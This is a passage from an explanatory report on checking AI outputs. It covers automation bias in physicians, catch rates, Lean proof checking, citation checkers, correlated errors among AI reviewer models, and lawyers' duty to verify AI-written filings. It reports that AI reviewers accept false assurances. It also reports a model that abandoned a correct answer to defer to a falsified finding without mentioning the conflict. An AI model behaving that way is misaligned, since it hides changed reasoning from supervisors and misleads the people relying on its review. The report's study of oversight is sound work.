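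The study also shows how much a reported rate of automation bias depends on its denominator. The 23 abandoned answers are only 3% of all decisions. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. In the other six cases, CORA was also right, but the physician still switched to a wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI. That 7% is a share of all 560 pairs of estimates, including those where the AI's advice was good, so it doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of bad advice.

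### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points better than the physicians did with its help. In the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, 48 of the physicians' first answers were right, but only 31 of their final answers were. Where CORA was right, 67 of their final answers were wrong. Compared with accepting all of CORA's answers, leaving the decision to physicians therefore avoided 31 errors and introduced 67.

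The cost formula for the benefits office left out this second kind of damage. Suppose s is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer makes wrong. If reviewers correct every error they catch, a human check reduces the number of errors only when

pq > (1 − p)s,

where p is the AI's error rate and q is the catch rate. With 2% of letters wrong and a catch rate of 60%, reviewers create more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about 1.2% of correct letters. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.6%, so the condition becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve. The office could protect itself by requiring reviewers to identify the document or rule that justifies a change.

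Earlier trials had raised doubts about what a doctor adds. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

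One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the tool well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a system for collaboration and tested it with 70 US physicians. The physician and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87% across 30 responses, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

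The pattern is common but not universal. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise meta-analyses in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians alone on average, although the size of the benefit varied and publication bias was a substantial risk. They also describe a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but physicians using it did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone and took longer than they did without it. Intelligibberish's *Human-AI Teams Outperform Both Humans and AI Alone* (2026) reports a counterexample from Emory University, where staff working with AI identified patients eligible for cancer trials more accurately than either staff or AI alone, with the largest advantage on complex criteria.

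These trials are good evidence for giving doctors an AI system, but much weaker evidence that adding a doctor makes the AI more accurate, at least on written cases. Such cases favour the AI because someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and typed up the relevant facts. A person can add more when they have information the system lacks, such as a patient's appearance, or can check the output against an original document, but Chanda and colleagues' physicians had neither advantage.

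According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians on five cognitive tasks in medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI. Even if AI does perform better on average, an organisation would still need a way to find the cases in which it is wrong, and a human check that lowers average accuracy is a poor way to do that.

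### What changes the catch rate

The evidence is mixed on whether deciding before seeing the AI's answer protects reviewers from its errors. The practice seems sensible because it gives them an independent judgment to compare with the AI's. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study all decided first, and they still gave up correct answers. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in overall scores, although physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers had not planted any errors, so the trial is a better guide to average performance than to how well physicians resist bad advice.

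Deciding first also exposes disagreements between staff and the AI, and the organisation can send those cases to a second person. Because staff have to do the work before they see the draft, an office might reserve this method for a sample of letters or for decisions that are especially hard to reverse.

The AI also has to answer independently. In the same trial, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it had been shown them, and in 3% when it had not. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When they gave the models a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, the share of answers that included it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The fall was almost 30 points for GPT-4o,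 while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. An AI that agrees with a doctor after being shown the doctor's opinion may be repeating it, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Making AI answers easier to check looks more promising than telling people to be careful. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how users respond to AI errors. They found that citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, probably because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

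This is hard to reconcile with the results for CORA, whose citations seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. A likely explanation is that a citation helps when the reader can check it quickly and get a clear answer. If a benefits letter gives a claimant's income and links to the payslip, a caseworker can compare the two numbers in seconds. A link to a relevant page of the rulebook looks just as reassuring, but the caseworker still has to work out whether the rule applies.

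General warnings about AI errors have worked poorly. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. An office that knows its drafting system often misreads irregular income should tell reviewers about that problem.

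Warnings about individual outputs may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberately wrong recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating of three LLMs. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these additions together, so it can't separate the effect of the general accuracy information from that of the traffic light, which is itself a machine check.

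Workload affects how people use advice, though not always how often it misleads them. When Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images, pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them. Time alone doesn't ensure a good check. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

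Most experiments also contain far more errors than a reviewer would see at work. Of the seven emissions figures that counted towards workers' results, four were wrong. The mammography suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. A reviewer at the benefits office might see one wrong letter in 50. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of images with an unusually high share of cancers. They detected more of the cancers and raised more false alarms than the original readers had in routine screening. If people looking for AI errors behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of them at work than in an experiment.

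Beck and colleagues tried a brief version of this test by making the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the next seven. But three correct figures are a poor substitute for months of correct letters, so the result is weak evidence about complacency on the job.

Accountability is the factor with the least useful recent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that appear to affect automation bias, but doesn't specify which forms help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a 75 pence bonus for the top 10% in accuracy, but the offer did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small, and competing for a prize is different from having to justify a decision. Still, the workers' difficulty with definitions suggests a limit to what any incentive can do. Accountability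 can make a caseworker check the payslip, but the caseworker can still make mistakes if they misunderstand the rule.

### Evidence from daily practice

Nearly all these results come from simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of LLM support for diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks. Participants in such studies have no patient in front of them, and the experimenters often choose the AI's errors.

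Simulations can exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with clearer effects used online workers, who knew little about the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. Simulations can also underestimate the problem, because in real work errors are rarer and staff have other things to do. A catch rate from a vignette study therefore can't be applied directly to a hospital or a benefits office.

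The best evidence from daily practice comes from a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians who had an AI support tool made better decisions, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, and the investigators found no evidence of harm, according to ReachMD's *AI Clinical Support Tool Improved Primary Care Decisions* (2026). The clinicians kept full responsibility throughout the trial.

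This is reassuring about how clinicians and the tool performed together in those clinics, but it does not show that the clinicians were good at catching errors. Outcomes could be similar because the tool made few serious mistakes, or because most patients would have recovered anyway.

An organisation can measure its own catch rate using the same method as the experiments. The benefits office could put letters with known errors into the review queue, count how many the reviewers stop, and remove the rest before posting. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, including omissions and misapplied rules, because a test made up of mistyped amounts would greatly overstate the catch rate.

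## Checks done by machines

A machine check could remove most of the cost of verifying outputs before relying on them. The benefits office's human check pays for itself only at error rates above about 1.4%, but a program that caught the same share of errors for 10 cents a letter, with no delay, would pay for itself even if only one letter in 12,000 was wrong. At that price, the office's main concern would be the errors the program misses. A program will tend to miss more errors if it shares training, data or assumptions with the system that wrote the letter.

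### Formal proof

The most independent check is a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. Many mathematicians use one called Lean, introduced in 2013, which reduces the need to check proofs repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A person or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof.

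*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, includes a simple example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply k. Lean's kernel accepts the proof if k is 1 but rejects it if k is 2, because it calculates that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Fluent writing that can mislead a human reviewer does not affect the kernel's result.

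In autumn 2026, an AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory was accepted after a check of this kind. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's system proved that a version of it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the Lean proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues announced that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but people had to judge whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.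 The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work, something Lean doesn't check.

People still have to judge whether a formal check on software covers what they need. Lean (2026), a presentation by the Lean project, includes a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller, so a program that never shrank a file could satisfy it.

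AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. But Xena warns that, in many cases, nobody has yet systematically run the further tests on the papers with Lean code.

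The kernel can also have bugs. One person used a bug in Lean to produce a sham proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that reviewers could easily spot the trick, but predicts that a similar fake will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. One defence is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people. If the kernels disagree, at least one has a bug.

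### Looking up sources

Many court and hospital documents cite sources that a program can look up, though few come with a formal proof. Looking up citations is useful in law, where courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented.

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a citation checker for Indian law. A language model answers a question, such as whether someone can apply for bail again after a refusal, and lists the cases it relies on. The checker looks up each case in a database and checks for any record that a later court overruled it or that it conflicts with another cited case. It also checks whether the cited statutes are still in force. If an answer cites a repealed statute or a case missing from the database, the model can revise it up to twice. If the answer still fails, the system declines to answer.

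In a small trial with 51 Supreme Court judgments, the checker accepted genuine citations and rejected fabricated ones, although some queries timed out. Bose says a result of "VALID" means that the cited cases are in the database, with no recorded overruling or conflict, not that the answer is right in law. The checker could therefore accept a real case cited for something the court never decided, and it would reject a real case that was missing from the database. It is also less independent than it looks, because a language model extracted the legal rules and the links between cases from the judgments, so the checker would miss any overruling that the model missed.

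Liu, Li and colleagues similarly argue in *Position* (2026) that when an AI system retrieves documents before answering, people can verify what a source says but not how the AI reasoned from it. They cite research in which legal AI tools with retrieval still hallucinated in 17% to 34% of queries. Real but unhelpful citations also seem to have misled many of the physicians who used CORA, and a green tick beside each citation might have made this worse. If invented sources account for 30% of a system's errors, a perfect citation checker catches only that 30%, and someone still has to read the sources to find the rest.

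A look-up check is much stronger for a fact such as a claimant's income, because a program can compare it directly with the tax authority's records. A match confirms the income if the record is right.

### A second AI model as reviewer

Judging whether a passage supports a claim requires some understanding of both, so an organisation might give this job to a second AI model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as a default method of AI oversight. The method depends on the two models making different mistakes.

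Suppose two AI reviewers read every letter, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same letters, they jointly miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two equally accurate reviewers, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for the cases in between becomes

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical).

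| Correlation between errors | Share of wrong letters that both miss | Number missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 16 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), their nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. As a panel, they did no better than the best single model. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

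Correlation matters just as much when one model writes and another reviews. Suppose each model, working alone, would get 2% of letters wrong. When the writer makes a mistake, the chance that the reviewer makes it too is 0.02 + 0.98ρ. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, this is about 40%, so a reviewer that is right 98% of the time would catch only about 60% of the writer's mistakes. The real correlation for benefits letters could be quite different, because researchers have mostly measured it on harder tasks with many more errors.

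Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer.

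A majority vote among models can be wrong even when some of them answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models' confidence may not help identify these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

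Using models from different companies to check each other's work helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts the share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so the office should choose a second reviewer mainly for its accuracy on benefits letters, and secondarily for its maker.

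An organisation doesn't need to know the right answers to detect some of the errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

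### When the evidence given to an AI reviewer is false

An AI reviewer can lose its independence if it also receives another tool's findings or a note that someone has already approved the draft, as the models that saw a clinician's reasoning did. Two 2026 studies tested this by giving models false evidence.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to find security flaws in computer code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors. In most audits, the model also saw notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, but others contained false claims that flawed code had a safety check or that repaired code lacked one. A careful reading of the function would have revealed either error.

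False assurances did more damage than false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models tested later. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it.

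By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds. So the model could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to work at first, but on new code the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. A separate checking step was more reliable. One call to the model tested each note against the code, and a second call did the audit with the refuted notes marked. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for another model, qwen-plus, was only six points and could have been due to chance.

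*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a much smaller pilot with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. It then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

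| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The pilot can't show that the newer models defer to human experts and not to tools, because it presented the two kinds of finding differently. The radiologist's finding arrived automatically as ordinary text, whereas the tool's finding arrived as structured data and only if the model used the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't use the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, and these were counted as resisting the false finding. The figures are also rough because the pilot ran fewer than the 251 cases planned.

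The models' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false finding. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm, then reported that the curve was missing, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A supervisor who read only the second explanation would have had no sign that the model had changed its answer.

For the benefits office, a note reading "income verified" may therefore be riskier than one reading "income missing". The office could have the reviewing model extract the income and dates from the claimant's file before it sees the draft letter or anyone's opinion of it. Ordinary software could then compare those facts with the letter.

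### Formal checks in law and medicine

Software could check the legal rules as well as the facts. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A small checker independent of the model would test the program, and the model would then explain the result in ordinary language.

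Deadlines suit this approach well. Under the German rules that Heydari and Leowald use as an example, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2026 would end on 31 February, which doesn't exist. The deadline therefore becomes 28 February, but that is a Saturday, so it moves to Monday, 2 March. Software can apply such rules without error once someone has stated them correctly. Catala has already helped reveal a bug in the software that France used to calculate family benefits.

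People would still have to check the translation, but one check would cover thousands of letters. If an expert spent 40 hours on it at $60 an hour, the cost would be 24 cents per letter over a year, although the expert would have to check it again whenever the rules changed.

Much of the law is harder to state formally. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. For such questions, Heydari and Leowald promise only a check on the structure of an argument. In a dispute about the US Congress's power to regulate commerce between states, the checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five factors in a legal test, but the language model would still decide whether the activity was "economic in nature". The check could catch some omissions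 that human reviewers would miss, but an argument can cover every factor and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Heydari and Leowald reply that uncertain terms become more definite as courts decide more cases. This is often true, but in one of their own examples, a US appeals court treated an earlier decision as settling whether a dredge was a "vessel", and the Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. A checker that relied on the earlier decision would have certified the wrong answer. Heydari and Leowald also acknowledge that their system could encode the wrong rule, and they have not yet compared its performance with that of other legal AI systems.

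In medicine, a program can compare a prescribed dose with the maximum for a patient's weight, but it can't prove from the patient's account of chest pain that a diagnosis is right.

Even when a formal check works perfectly, someone has to answer for the result. If a letter correctly applies a badly translated rule to a wrong income figure, it will pass the check, and the claimant will appeal against the office. The expert who approved the translation and the caseworker who entered the income could then blame each other, or the software, unless the office has decided beforehand who is responsible for what.

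## The duty to check every output in courts and legal practice

Courts have largely settled that the person who signs a legal filing is responsible for any AI errors in it. Lawyers have to check AI output before they file it, which makes law the clearest example of verification before reliance. This duty is older than generative AI. In US federal courts, for example, lawyers who sign a filing have long certified that they made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have some basis in law.

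### From *Mata v. Avianca* to New York's Part 161

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research when an airline asked the court to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, finding that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court.

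Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example, and it briefly appeared in the databases that lawyers use for checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, both loaded the decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, and replaced the text with an image within a few days.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as Williams quotes it. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts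 themselves and found them accurate, they may not have to read every contract in the large set.

The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting one, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority, which is law the court must follow.

In *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment on two cases, the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. It did not set lighter checks for some uses than for others. In one case, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done partly with AI tools. The duty also applies when lawyers rely on somebody else's research,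 just as they are responsible for relying on a trainee's work. The judges thought that guidance alone was not enough and called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

New York's rule on AI in court papers, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) puts the requirement to make sure that papers prepared with AI contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material only in a model rule, which each court may adopt or ignore. A notice from the court system (2026) describes Part 161 more broadly, as requiring lawyers who use AI to "carefully review" their papers for such material. Where a court adopts the model rule, anyone who signs a paper certifies that the review took place. Elsewhere, the older duties still apply, and a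 signature certifies that the paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument.

Part 161 also sets a policy against making people disclose that they used AI, on the ground that their duties are the same either way. Some judges disagree. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they have verified its accuracy, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rules on AI.

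A recent English case suggests that disclosure rules will miss some errors. A senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lawyers who think they have only used a search engine may see nothing to disclose, but they would still discover the mistake if they had to look up every case they cite.

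### When the check happens but the error still gets through

In July 2026 a California appeal court considered a brief containing invented quotations. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces much of the decision, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*. The lawyer had used AI to add material to the brief during breaks in another trial, and said he had asked his paralegal to verify the quotations. The paralegal had verified an earlier draft and, after a short exchange, believed the lawyer had verified the additions himself.

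The court ordered the lawyer to pay $1,500. It held that his plan would have been improper even if the paralegal had carried it out, because lawyers must personally read the main authorities their arguments depend on. This rule is stricter than the general principle that a lawyer answers for other people's work, which would let a firm delegate the whole check and accept the blame if it failed.

Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a lawyer told the appeal court that he had spotted fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. The lawyer had an obvious reason to prefer this account to admitting that he never checked, but the failure he described is an ordinary one in any office that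 keeps several versions of a document.

It also shows that the earlier calculations were wrong to assume an organisation stops every error its reviewers catch. Suppose a law firm's reviewers catch 90% of drafts with invented citations, and the corrected version replaces the faulty one in 95% of those cases. The firm then stops 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the faulty drafts. If the reviewers caught every faulty draft, the firm would still stop only 95% of them.

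Hopkins recommends attaching each approval to a specific version, so that nobody can replace the document the reviewer saw without anyone noticing. A firm could also make looking up the citations its last step, using the exact file it is about to submit. That would probably have exposed the invented authorities in *JMOR*, and it would have covered the additions made in *Del Biaggio* after the paralegal's check.

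Co-counsel who sign a brief without checking it can also face penalties. In a Kansas patent case, the judge fined one lawyer $5,000 after he took responsibility for citations ChatGPT had invented, and fined two of his co-counsel $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in a Delaware case broke conduct rules, but the judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute.

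Williams cites a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% also reported using at least one AI tool at work, and 30% used AI for legal research. New York's guidelines recommend that judges check AI output independently before relying on it. An invented case in a judgment may be worse than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the judgment unless someone gets it corrected.

### What the number of cases can and can't show

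*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The total was 2,184 on 12 October, when Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

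Charlotin's database counts court decisions, so an invented citation enters it only if the person filing it misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, and the court discusses it in a decision that Charlotin finds. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted papers in one year, 2% of them contain an invented case, and one in ten of those leads to a decision. The database gains 200 entries. If lawyers file 200,000 such papers the next year and only 1% contain an invented case, the database gains another 200, although the error rate has halved.

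The count is also a poor measure of compliance. It leaves out lawyers who breach the duty by filing AI research without reading it if every citation turns out to be genuine, and it can include one who read every case but overlooked a single altered quotation. Not every entry records a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, because courts often give warnings instead.

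Penalties depend partly on the failure to check, but also heavily on how honest lawyers are after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

In the same February decision, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", but later figures make that look too pessimistic. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

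The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding old decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 entries in the database in late December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the current total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so he seems to have added more than 230 older cases since that report. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

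Meanwhile, AI use has been rising. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text flagged as AI-generated grew from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If lawyers and litigants are using AI more and courts are finding fewer invented cases, the number of invented cases per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. But this is weak evidence that people have become more careful, since a model that invents fewer cases would lower the count even if nobody checked.

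### Which lawyers and which tools

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses Charlotin's data to study 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible for the filings, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

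Pfefferkorn explains the pattern by small-firm lawyers' heavy caseloads and lack of support, which make a tool that promises to save time especially attractive. The figures can't establish whether workload or carelessness is to blame, or whether small firms are more prone to these errors at all. Small and solo practices make up much of the US profession, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing because they have more staff to check citations, although two firms with over 1,000 lawyers were among the 129.

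Specialist legal products are not a complete solution. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six of Pfefferkorn's cases and Lexis's in three. In Vaquill's larger sample, 117 US entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned ChatGPT but let staff file output from Westlaw's assistant unchecked would still be at risk.

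The best-known error rates for these tools are old. Williams cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58% to 82% of questions about case law. The study mentioned earlier, in which legal research tools failed on up to about a third of queries, compared them with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current tools are probably better, but the studies can't show by how much. They also counted wrong answers of every kind, so even when they were new, a lawyer could not learn from them how often a tool would invent a citation.

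### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams considers this lack of evidence the main weakness of the legal duties. To decide how much checking a tool needs on a given task, a lawyer must know how often it fails at that task, how serious the failures are and how easily a reviewer notices them. Williams, who works in the New York court system, examined the state's rules, policies, bar reports and training materials and found repeated calls for error rates and independent testing, but almost no examples of either. Williams argues that legal institutions substitute procedures for this evidence: training, written policies, approval of tools, small private trials, and human review, though nobody has measured what share of errors that review catches.

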